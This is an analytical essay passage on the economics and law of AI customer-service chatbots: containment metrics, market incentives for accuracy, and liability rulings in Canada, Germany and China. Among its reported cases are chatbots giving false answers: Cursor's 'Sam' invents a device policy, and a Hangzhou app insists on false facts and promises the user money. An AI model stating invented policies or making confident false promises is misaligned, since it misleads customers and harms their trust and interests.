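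The simple model also left out the cost of employees' time. If one in five wrong answers leads to a complaint and each complaint takes one $13.50 contact, the company pays another $2.70 per wrong answer, for a total of $12.70 instead of $10. The $900,000 improvement would then save it $381,000 instead of $300,000, so the company would still decline to make it.

### How containment targets reward giving up

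Judging an AI system by its containment rate can make these incentives worse. In the earlier example of 100 conversations, the company could improve the answers so that the system solves the problem for 10 of the customers who would have given up. Or it could make its phone number harder to find, so that 10 of the customers who would have reached an employee give up instead.

| Outcome per 100 conversations | Before | Better answers | Hidden phone number |
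|---|---|---|---|
| System solves the problem | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Customer gives up | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| Customer reaches an employee | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 70% | 80% |

Better answers help 10 customers but leave the containment rate unchanged and save no employee time. Hiding the phone number raises the rate by 10 percentage points and saves $135. At 1,000,000 conversations a year, the annual saving would be $1.35 million. A manager with a containment target would have good reason to hide the number.

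The manager might not even realise that customers were giving up. As Brinsa argues, nobody has to design a system to wear people down.

Containment and accuracy can also improve together. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) tested a new AI agent on real questions about a referral programme that gives customers bonuses for inviting friends. Over eight days, they randomly assigned about 17,500 conversations to the new agent and about 17,500 to the company's older bot.

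| Result | Older bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without an employee | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers who made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The new agent also reduced the time employees spent per customer by 30.4%. The lower rates of errors and repeat contact suggest that it did more than discourage customers from asking for help, but neither rate measures how many customers gave up for good.

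An earlier trial in the same study shows why containment isn't enough to judge an agent. Two versions had containment rates of 82.2% and 84.4%, but experts found critical errors in 3.1% of the first version's reviewed conversations and 0.9% of the second's. Someone who looked only at containment would have thought the two were about equally good. The company avoided this mistake by having experts review conversations and requiring a critical error rate below 5%.

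### When cheaper service helps customers anyway

AI can make mistakes and still leave customers better off overall. A company that spends less on customer service can charge lower prices, and AI often answers immediately, which saves customers the wait for an employee. American consumers spent an average of 13 hours a year waiting on customer service calls, according to a 2013 report that Dukes and Zhu cite.

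If employees at the invented company would have been wrong in only 2% of conversations, the AI system adds 30,000 wrong answers a year. Each wrong answer costs customers $46 on average, for a total of $1.38 million, or $1.38 for each of the 1,000,000 conversations. If a customer's time is worth $20 an hour, that equals just over four minutes.

If the AI system saves the average customer five minutes, customers gain as a group even if prices stay the same. They would also gain if the company cut prices by more than $1.38 per conversation, though it may keep the savings. If employees make as many mistakes as the system does, customers benefit from any time it saves. These conditions aren't hard to meet, so AI customer service may well be good for most customers.

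However, the gains and losses go to different people. A million customers each save a few minutes, while 30,000 lose an average of $46. If the system keeps failing on the same difficult requests, some customers will lose repeatedly.

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, show how a chatbot could also improve the service that employees provide. In their mathematical model, a company chooses how many employees to hire and how well to train its chatbot. The chatbot takes some requests and the company doesn't necessarily cut staff, so employees can have more time to try solutions before passing a customer to an expert, or to explain the problem themselves to the expert.

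This result depends on generous assumptions. Customers know how well the chatbot and the employees perform, and they can choose between them. If the chatbot fails, it always passes the customer to an expert who solves the problem. Nobody believes a false answer or gets stuck in a loop. The model therefore fits parcel tracking much better than disputed refunds, especially if the company makes its employees hard to reach.

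Lower prices are also less certain when the savings come from discouraging claims. If a company cuts prices with the money from refused refunds, the customers it wrongly refused are paying for everyone else's discount. In Dukes's earlier model, higher hassle costs raise both prices and profits.

Even if customers are better off with AI than without it, they could gain more from a more accurate system. The $900,000 improvement would cost 90 cents per conversation and save customers an average of $1.38, so they would be 48 cents better off on average even if the company charged them the full cost. But the company would have to persuade them to pay more for accuracy they can't easily check.

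## Whether competition rewards accurate answers

The main argument for relying on competition instead of rules is that a company that saves money by tolerating wrong answers may lose customers. A shop with an inaccurate chatbot should lose business to a shop with an accurate one, so both have a reason to make their chatbots accurate.

Competition rewards accurate answers only if customers notice wrong ones and blame the company for them. Customers also have to be able to compare companies before they buy, and to leave without much expense. The company has to earn enough from them to want to keep them.

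The appliance company shows how strong the pressure would have to be. Its $900,000 improvement would have paid for itself if each wrong answer had cost it $26 in lost business instead of $6. At $200 of profit per customer, that requires

$26 ÷ $200 = 13%

of the customers who get a wrong answer to leave, instead of 3%. Only 40% of them notice the mistake, so about one in three of those who notice would have to leave. That is a lot to expect after a loss of $50.

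### Which mistakes customers can detect

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson's 1970 classification separates search goods, which people can inspect before buying, from experience goods, which they have to try before they can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even afterward. Car repairs are a typical case, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

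Some of a chatbot's mistakes are like bad wine and others are like unnecessary car repairs.

| Wrong answer | How the customer might find out | Closest type of good |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot keeps sending the same menu | They notice during the conversation | Experience |
| It cancels the wrong phone line | The line stops working | Experience |
| It denies that a contract has an exit fee | They read the contract or receive the bill | Experience, often after a delay |
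| It leaves out a returns deadline | The shop rejects their late return | Experience, if they try to return the item |
| It wrongly refuses a refund | They check the policy and their own records | Credence, for those who don't check |

Competition should therefore reduce loops the most and wrongly refused refunds the least. Those refusals also earn the company money, $30 each in the earlier example. A company could fix everything that drives customers away while its agent still misapplies the returns policy.

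Markets can keep sellers honest even when buyers can't judge what they need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, show that experts will choose prices that make honesty profitable under three conditions. Customers must be alike, taking a diagnosis to another expert must be impractical, and either customers can verify which treatment they received or a liability rule protects them from inadequate treatment.

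A driver can check a repair by asking the mechanic for the old part, but a bank customer checking an AI system's answer would need a transcript of the chat, the full policy and perhaps the bank's own records. Without these, the customer depends on liability to keep the answers accurate, and liability puts little pressure on a company that compensates customers for only one wrong answer in ten.

### What customers respond to

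Customers react to AI customer service, but not necessarily to its accuracy. Two randomised experiments on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrate this.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer service employees in early 2024. About half of them had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which they could send, edit or ignore. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 employees in August 2024. About half of them supervised an AI agent that talked to customers about standard problems, and took over when necessary.

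| Effect on the chats | AI suggests replies to employees | AI agent talks to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1.1% shorter | 16.8% shorter |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | 0.04 higher | 0.41 lower |
| Repeat contact about the same problem | No significant change | No significant change |

Employees with AI suggestions got slightly better ratings but, judging by repeat contacts, didn't solve more problems. The AI agent finished 35% of its chats on its own. Customers came back about as often after these as after similar chats with employees, which suggests the agent didn't solve fewer problems, but they gave ratings 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues think the lower ratings were probably due to the agent's style of communication.

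Counting repeat contacts misses customers who believed a false answer. Customers also rated only about one chat in six, and the AI agent dates from 2024, so customers may like current agents better. But if ratings predict which customers leave, competition may reward a pleasant manner more than a correct answer.

The customers most likely to leave were probably those who became frustrated with the AI agent before the software transferred them to an employee. They rated their chats 0.93 points lower than customers in similar chats handled entirely by employees, and were 6 percentage points more likely to contact the company again. Employees who took over these chats wrote less and did less to find a solution than after other handovers.

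Alibaba could easily have missed this in its overall figures, because ratings across all chats did not change significantly. Fewer than 6% of chats were the standard kind that the agent could handle, and employees with an AI agent got better ratings on the rest, perhaps because they had more time.

A more recent trial by Stoianov and colleagues also suggests that customers may not notice an improvement. Their new agent made far fewer errors than the older bot, yet customers asked for an employee about as often (11.7% and 11.8%). Repeat contacts fell, but the difference between the two systems shrank from 5.2 percentage points after two days to 2.9 after five, possibly because some customers took several days to discover that their problem was still there.

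AI can also improve service by helping employees, as Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) found in *Generative AI at Work*. They studied 5,172 support employees at a large American software company. Of these, 1,636 received an AI assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. They compared changes in these employees' performance with changes among employees who did not have the assistant at the time.

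The assistant increased the number of problems employees solved per hour by 15%. Less experienced and less skilled employees worked faster and better, while the quality of the best employees' work fell slightly. On average, the share of problems solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, an increase that could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction barely changed.

AI can raise the quality of some employees' answers, but this study can't show how well it would do without them, because an employee decided whether to use each suggestion. That reduced the risk of a false one reaching the customer. The company gained mainly through lower costs, because it got more from each hour of work while its customers were about as satisfied as before.

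### Why a good reputation has to be profitable

Suppose customers do notice mistakes and tell each other about them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that even if no court could make a company deliver the quality it promised, it will do so as long as its future profit from satisfied customers is worth more than it could gain by cheating them once.

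For example, suppose a shop earns $100,000 a year more than its owners could make elsewhere. At an interest rate of 5%, this income is worth

$100,000 ÷ 0.05 = $2 million

today. The shop could save $900,000 by letting its chatbot become less accurate than it promised. If every customer found out and left, the shop would lose $2 million to save $900,000, so it keeps its promise. The extra profit works like a deposit that the shop forfeits if it cheats, and customers fund this deposit by paying higher prices. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise finds that high-quality goods have to sell for more than they cost to make, because otherwise sellers would cut quality and profit before buyers caught on.

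Tougher price competition can therefore make companies less careful. If rivals force the shop's extra profit down to $30,000 a year, its reputation is worth only $600,000, so the shop would gain by saving the $900,000 even if every customer left.

The example also assumes that bad news reaches everyone. If only a quarter of customers leave, the shop loses $500,000 of its $2 million and still makes more by cheating. Klein and Leffler note that cheating becomes more tempting when news spreads poorly, people forget or new customers keep arriving. They add that people learn more about a large company from friends and family, because more of their friends and family have used it. In this respect, a big bank has more reason to be careful than a small one.

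Competition also rewards accuracy only if customers know which company to blame for a wrong answer. If they can't tell, the damage to reputation is spread across the industry. Most customers know whose chatbot they are using, but they may still blame AI in general. Someone who expects every bank's chatbot to be equally bad has little reason to change banks.

Even when customers blame the right company, competition is slow to punish it. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay. An AI agent can start saving a company money in its first month, while customers may take years to leave. A manager who expects to change jobs before they leave has even less reason to worry about wrong answers.

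More encouragingly, Rogerson (1983) finds in *Reputation and Product Quality* that better companies attract more customers even when buyers can judge quality only imperfectly after using a product. Fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied, and word of mouth brings in more new ones. A company can therefore benefit from accuracy even if customers miss many of its mistakes, although the benefit may be too small to pay for a large improvement.

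### Which customers a company tries to keep

People can compare broadband prices in minutes, but they can't easily find out how a company will handle a billing dispute until they have one. A shopper could check a chatbot's description of a shop's returns policy against the website, but that wouldn't show whether the chatbot applies the policy correctly to a real return. Without published accuracy figures, most people will choose by price and reputation.

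Competition also gives some customers more influence than others. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a company with market power sets quality to suit its marginal customers, who are close to leaving, rather than its average customer.

Suppose a broadband company has 1,000 customers. Of these, 900 would stay after a small price rise, and a more accurate AI agent would be worth $10 a year to each of them. The other 100 are ready to leave but rarely contact the company, so accuracy is worth only $1 a year to each. The better agent costs $2,000 a year, much less than its total value of

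900 × $10 + 100 × $1 = $9,100.

But the company can raise its price by only $1 before the 100 start to leave, which brings in $1,000. If it charged everyone another $10, it would collect $9,000 more from the 900 but lose the 100, who bring in $200 of profit each, or $20,000 in total. So it keeps the less accurate agent.

If the customers most ready to leave care most about accuracy, a company may spend more on it than the average customer would want. In customer service, though, those customers seem more likely to care less about accuracy than average. People choosing between broadband companies often have no problem to solve yet, while older or less confident customers may need more help and be slower to switch.

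### Shops and phone companies

Online shops probably have the best reason to answer accurately before a sale. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a large international shopping site randomly gave some customers a chatbot that answered questions about products. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with no live help before purchase. Product returns and ratings did not get worse, so the chatbot probably didn't win many of the extra sales by misleading people.

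The study didn't check whether the chatbot's answers were accurate, and its polished replies may have persuaded people as well as informed them. One of the researchers worked for the site and two others consulted for it. But the result makes sense, because a helpful answer about a kettle can produce a sale within minutes. After the sale, though, an accurate answer may require the shop to give a refund.

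A shopper who is wrongly refused a refund can shop elsewhere next time at no extra cost, but a phone customer who leaves mid-contract may have to pay an exit fee. If the fee is £200 and the customer expects further mistakes to cost £50, it makes sense to stay. By the time the contract ends, the customer may have forgotten the mistake or care more about the price of the next deal.

Lost business can still matter to a company whose customers are under contract, because each customer may be worth more. The appliance company loses 3% of the affected customers, each worth $200, or $6 per affected customer. A phone company would lose the same amount if only 1% left but each was worth $600. A company's incentive to be accurate therefore depends on both the share of customers who leave and how much each is worth.

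When there are only a few sellers, managers who look only at their total number of customers might also never realise that more accurate answers would help them. Suppose three phone companies each lose 30,000 customers a year because of wrong answers, and these customers divide evenly between the other two. Each company also gains 30,000, so its total stays the same. A company that improved its agent would keep more of its own customers and continue to attract its rivals'.

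Switching also helps customers less if rival companies' AI agents make the same mistakes. This could happen if the companies buy from the same vendor, although some would still set up their agents better than others.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Cursor

Three companies had public trouble with AI customer service in 2025, but only one of the cases clearly involved a wrong answer.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in February 2024 that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, about two-thirds of the total. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said Klarna had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). The company began testing a new group of human agents who could work remotely.

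Klarna's retreat from AI, as many people saw it, was small. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first". CX Dive reported that the assistant still handled two-thirds of enquiries and that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since its launch. The plan didn't necessarily mean more human agents overall, because Siemiatkowski hoped the new agents would replace a few thousand outsourced ones, as PYMNTS reported in *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

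He later told an audience in London that the change didn't mean mass rehiring, according to ITPro. By early 2026 Klarna was reporting that the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

Klarna's case suggests that companies worry about losing customers through poor service. Siemiatkowski said that, for the sake of the brand, customers should know they could always reach a person. But "quality" can mean tone or patience as well as accuracy. The drop in repeat issues also suggests that wrong answers did not become much more common, although that figure would miss customers who gave up.

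Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, according to Information Age. It reversed the decision in August and apologised to the employees. The bank told HRD, a human resources publication, that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*).

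People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bank claimed AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, which the union disputed. Even if the bank was right, that is only about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 jobs, which seems too few to make them all redundant unless the calls were very long.

Pressure from employees explains the reversal better than competition does. The Finance Sector Union had brought a case before Australia's workplace tribunal and was expecting another hearing on August 25. Publicity may have helped too. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* pointed out that the reversal coincided with a government meeting that discussed rules for AI. The bank admitted to misjudging how many employees it needed, not to giving customers wrong answers or losing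 their business.

Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, is a better example of customers reacting to a wrong answer. In April 2025, some users found that switching devices logged them out. One emailed customer support, and an AI system called "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription as a security feature, eWeek reported. No such policy existed. Anysphere later said the reply was wrong, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*.

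By then the reply had spread on Reddit and Hacker News, two sites popular with programmers. Fortune described "a wave of cancellations", while CCStartup (2025) mentioned several users who announced theirs publicly. It is unclear how many others cancelled without announcing it, or how much business Cursor lost.

Market discipline was unusually likely to work at Cursor because the supposed policy affected all users, they could compare their experiences in public, and some were willing to cancel at once. A customer wrongly refused a £60 refund is much less likely to attract attention.

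Yet users cancelled over the supposed policy because they believed the answer, not because they had caught the mistake. If "Sam" had wrongly promised unlimited devices, they would have been pleased. Competition hurt the company here because the false answer was bad news for customers. A false answer that pleases customers until their next bill might help the company for a while.

### If customers have their own AI agents

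Customers' own AI agents could remove several of these obstacles. An agent could save each conversation, compare the answer with the company's published policy and file a complaint in seconds. It could also look for another provider and handle the paperwork for switching. If agents shared their records, thousands of customers could learn of one customer's bad experience, much as Klein and Leffler assume.

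The table shows how this applies to the appliance company. Its figures are based on the assumptions that half of complaints still succeed, that a customer whose complaint succeeds receives $40, and that lost business rises in proportion to the number of mistakes customers notice.

| | Without agents | Agents catch most mistakes | Agents catch every mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers noticed | 40% | 80% | 100% |
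| Share of those that lead to a complaint | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Compensation rate, p | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Average compensation | $4.00 | $12.80 | $16.00 |
| Average lost business | $6.00 | $12.00 | $15.00 |
| Company's cost per wrong answer | $10.00 | $24.80 | $31.00 |

At $30 for each error prevented, the company would turn down the $900,000 improvement if agents caught 80% of mistakes, but would accept it if they caught them all. If agents also made switching easier, the company would lose more business, so it could accept the improvement even if they caught fewer mistakes.

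Agents would be most useful for mistakes they can check against a public document or the customer's own emails. An agent could confirm that a return on day 40 falls within a 60-day limit. It would struggle to show that a bank had misread its own internal records, because it couldn't see them. It would also make mistakes, and if it disputed a correct answer, the company would have to spend money handling the complaint.

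Agents could even weaken the incentive to be accurate if they compared only prices. Companies would then have to compete harder on price, which would reduce the extra profit that makes a good reputation worth protecting.

Another risk is that agents distrust every company equally. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports simulations of a credence-goods market in which language models played both experts and customers. Even when customers could verify which treatment they received, no AI customer approached an AI expert. The customers expected a 50% chance of inadequate treatment, so they did better on average by staying away.

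In a simulated market, AI agents acting as customers avoided even experts whose prices gave them no financial reason to cheat. This caution was mostly justified, but it left honest experts without customers too. A real market is much more complex, and newer models may behave differently. Still, an agent can reward an accurate company only if it can tell that company apart from the others.

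## When the company must pay for what its chatbot said

The law may make a company pay for a chatbot's wrong answer even if its customers stay. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have both held companies responsible for false statements by their own chatbots, and regulators in Britain and New Zealand have warned businesses to expect the same. A Chinese court ruled in favour of an AI company, but that case involved a general-purpose assistant rather than a customer service chatbot.

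### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it accepted no applications after the trip.

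An employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed applying for it after the flight. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and then one back for C$845.38. He applied for the reduction on November 17 and exchanged emails with the airline for almost three months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page. The airline did not refund the difference.

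Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove five things. Negligent misrepresentation occurs when someone suffers a loss by reasonably relying on a false statement that was made without reasonable care.

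| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was providing a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's policy page |
| Air Canada was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another |
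| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal took the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

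The airline also relied on its tariff, which sets out its terms for passengers. It described the relevant part but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal rejected this defence for lack of proof.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which it calculated as the difference between the price of the two tickets and what they would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The tribunal made two C$10 mistakes in its addition, and its own list of fares, charges and taxes gives a difference of C$670.88.

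### What the ruling leaves open

Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision, although they may find its reasoning persuasive. This one also rests on little evidence. Air Canada, represented by an employee, didn't explain how it had built or tested the chatbot. A better-prepared company might produce a contract term limiting its responsibility for chatbot answers, and the tribunal didn't decide whether such a term would work.

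Air Canada also didn't say whether the chatbot was a language model. It probably wasn't, since Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The airline's employee also wrote that the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which sounds like correcting a fixed reply.

A company is easy to call careless if it wrote a false reply itself. Anyone at Air Canada could have compared the reply with the policy page before launch. But a company that uses a language model might test 10,000 conversations, find no mistakes about refunds, and still mislead the next customer. It could then argue that it had taken reasonable care. The customer would struggle to rebut this because the company has all the test results.

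### Misleading customers without carelessness

Consumer law can avoid this difficulty, because it can forbid a misleading statement even if the company was careful.

The CMA's guidance of March 9, 2026 applies British consumer law to AI agents. Businesses must accurately answer questions about prices, products and customers' rights, and must not make those rights difficult to use. The CMA advises them to test an agent before launch, have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly, and correct problems quickly. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

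New Zealand's Commerce Commission published similar guidance on November 18, 2026. A business can be responsible under the Fair Trading Act if its chatbot promises a refund policy that the business doesn't offer, even if it bought the chatbot from an outside provider, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). The maximum penalty for a business is NZ$600,000, but each breach can bring a separate penalty. The commission also recommends that businesses test their chatbots regularly.

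Neither document creates new law. They show how two regulators interpret existing law, and a court could disagree with them.

A German court has applied consumer law to a company's own chatbot. Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors, known in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors but not specialists in plastic surgery. In April 2025 someone asked its chatbot whether they were, and it said yes and offered to book an appointment. When asked two further questions, it gave the directors specialist titles that don't exist.

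A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued Aesthetify and later published the judgment. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that its source material contained no false statements about the directors' qualifications. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on May 12, 2026. The company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control its answers. After the complaint, it had easily stopped the false replies by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist".

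The court didn't have to find that Aesthetify had been careless. It added that the company would have lost even if carelessness had been required, because patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the company should have made sure before launch that the chatbot answered correctly.

Aesthetify also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles, which were accurate. The judges rejected this. They thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, although they cited no research. Their better argument was that the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it expected customers to distrust the answers.

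DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm and Air Canada cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The Hamm ruling was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

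### The Munich ruling on Google

A better-known German case involved harm to third parties rather than customers. On May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results (LG München I, 2026). The press reported the ruling on June 9.

Two related publishing companies complained about the summary people saw when they searched for one company's name with the German word for "scam". The summary described the company as a scam and listed subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never took place. It had confused the publishers with other businesses.

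Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine is liable for a linked page only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court found that the summaries were Google's own statements because Google's system evaluated the search results and reworded them. The summaries also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

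Google's lawyers argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court accepted that this might be true but held Google liable anyway. German law already protects people from false statements on a newspaper's front page, even if a reader could learn the truth by turning to the article inside. The court thought the same protection should apply to a summary that reads as a complete answer and carries no warning that it may be unreliable. It also noted that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

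The publishers sued under the law that protects a company's reputation, because Google's summaries had damaged theirs. They had not relied on the summaries themselves, so the case does not decide what Google would owe a user who believed a false summary and lost money. The court's answer to the argument that users can check the summaries is still relevant to customer service, because companies with chatbots make the same argument.

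The injunction is preliminary. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal in June. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) quoted a statement in which Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify".

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) argues that German courts are converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its AI system says. It cites rulings from Munich and Hamm, a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication, and a September 2025 Frankfurt case, which Google won. The Frankfurt court accepted that a false summary could be unlawful but found that this one wasn't false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The courts do seem to be moving in the same direction, but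 they relied on different laws, and only the Hamm case was about a company misleading its own customers.

### A Chinese ruling for the AI company

The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in December 2025. A man named Liang had asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the app insisted that it was right. It then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

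The court dismissed Liang's claim, as CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains. The court found that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system can't make a legal commitment of its own, the company had never intended to make this one, and Liang couldn't reasonably rely on it. For the false information, Liang had to show that the company was at fault and that he had suffered a loss. The court found no loss. It also found no fault, because the company had used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy and had displayed clear warnings that answers might be wrong. Neither side appealed.

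This ruling helps developers of general-purpose assistants, but it may not help a shop or an airline much. The court thought no company could check answers about every subject, but an airline needs to check only answers about its own flights and policies, which it knows better than anyone. An airline also sets up its chatbot specifically to tell customers about those policies, so it would have a harder time denying that the answers came from the company.

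In *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, Liang, a lawyer with no reported relation to the claimant, draws a similar lesson from recent Chinese rulings. She expects courts to demand more from companies that have more control over an AI system and profit more from it.

### Why the deployer should usually pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law can reduce the total cost of accidents by making the party that could have avoided them most cheaply pay for them. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, this least-cost avoider is usually the company that deployed it. The company chooses the vendor, supplies the documents and decides which requests the chatbot may handle. It can also test the chatbot before launch and read its conversations afterwards. The company also keeps the money it saves by using the chatbot.

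The main alternative is to expect customers to check. If each of the invented company's customers spent five minutes checking an answer, and their time was worth $20 an hour, checking would cost about $1.67 per conversation, or $1.67 million a year. Even if customers caught all 50,000 wrong answers, each catch would cost about $33. The company could prevent many of these errors for $30 each with its $900,000 improvement, and some for 50 cents each by rewriting an outdated help page. Checking would also use the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

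Customers don't have to check everything. Someone about to spend C$1,600 on flights has good reason to take five minutes to read the fare rules, and it would be wasteful for the law to assume that nobody ever should. But a careful customer in Moffatt's position would have found two contradictory statements from the same airline. Only Air Canada knew which was right, and it could have corrected the other for every customer at once.

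Sometimes someone other than the company could prevent the mistake more easily. If a customer gives the wrong purchase date, the company can't be expected to know. If a vendor's software makes the same mistake at 200 shops, the vendor can correct it once for all of them. The customer can still claim from the shop, which can then try to recover the money from the vendor.

### Strict liability or negligence

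A company can be liable only when it was careless (negligence) or whenever its chatbot causes a loss (strict liability). Both rules can give a company reason to make worthwhile improvements if courts apply them well and customers make claims. But the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence, unlike strict liability, gives a company too little reason to consider how often it should do something risky, because a company that has taken reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen.

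The earlier example with simple and difficult requests shows the difference. The AI agent gets 40% of the difficult requests wrong, and each wrong answer costs the customer $40, not counting lost time. Suppose this error rate is the best anyone can reasonably achieve with current technology, and employees get 7% of the same requests wrong. If every customer claimed, and self-service and employees cost Gartner's medians of $1.84 and $13.50, strict liability would have the following effect.

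| Cost to the company per difficult request | AI agent | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the request | $1.84 | $13.50 |
| Average compensation | $16.00 | $2.80 |
| Total | $17.84 | $16.30 |

Under strict liability, the company would give difficult requests to employees, because compensating customers for the AI agent's mistakes would cost more than the agent saves. Under negligence, the company would owe no compensation if it had taken reasonable care, so it would compare only the agent's cost of $1.84 with an employee's cost of $13.50 and let the agent handle those requests.

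A negligence rule also encourages companies to collect evidence that they were careful. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that liability without fault makes companies invest in reducing harm instead of in "bureaucratic processes that render them blameless". This criticism is fair, but some paperwork, such as a record of which answers failed in testing, helps prevent mistakes.

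### The AI system as the company's agent

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, reach a similar conclusion without economic analysis. They argue that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it that way. A company is bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name and liable for errors in summaries its human writers produce. If using AI removed this responsibility, companies would have a reason to replace people with AI even when the AI did the job worse.

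Their argument about incentives is strong. Employees and the AI system at the invented company do the same work, and a customer who loses $40 to a mistake loses the same amount whether an employee or the AI system made it. If the company had to pay only for employees' mistakes, the AI system would look cheaper than it is.

The comparison with an agent is less exact as a description of current law. A legal agent is normally a person, and the Hangzhou court refused to treat an AI system as one. But a court can hold a company liable without using this comparison or deciding a chatbot's legal status. The Canadian tribunal did this by treating the chatbot as part of a website, and the Hamm court did it by treating a chatbot as a technical tool that the company used to communicate.

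Comparing a chatbot to an employee also limits what the company owes. A company isn't bound by everything an employee says, particularly if the customer knows that the employee has no authority to say it. If a trainee in a phone shop offered a customer free service for life, the customer would have good reason to check with a manager.

### Would liability end useful services?

Companies can't eliminate every error, and strict liability doesn't require them to. If preventing one more mistake would cost $60 and the mistake would cost society $50, the company should accept the mistake and compensate the customer. Similarly, a shop that posts glassware replaces the few glasses that break on the way.

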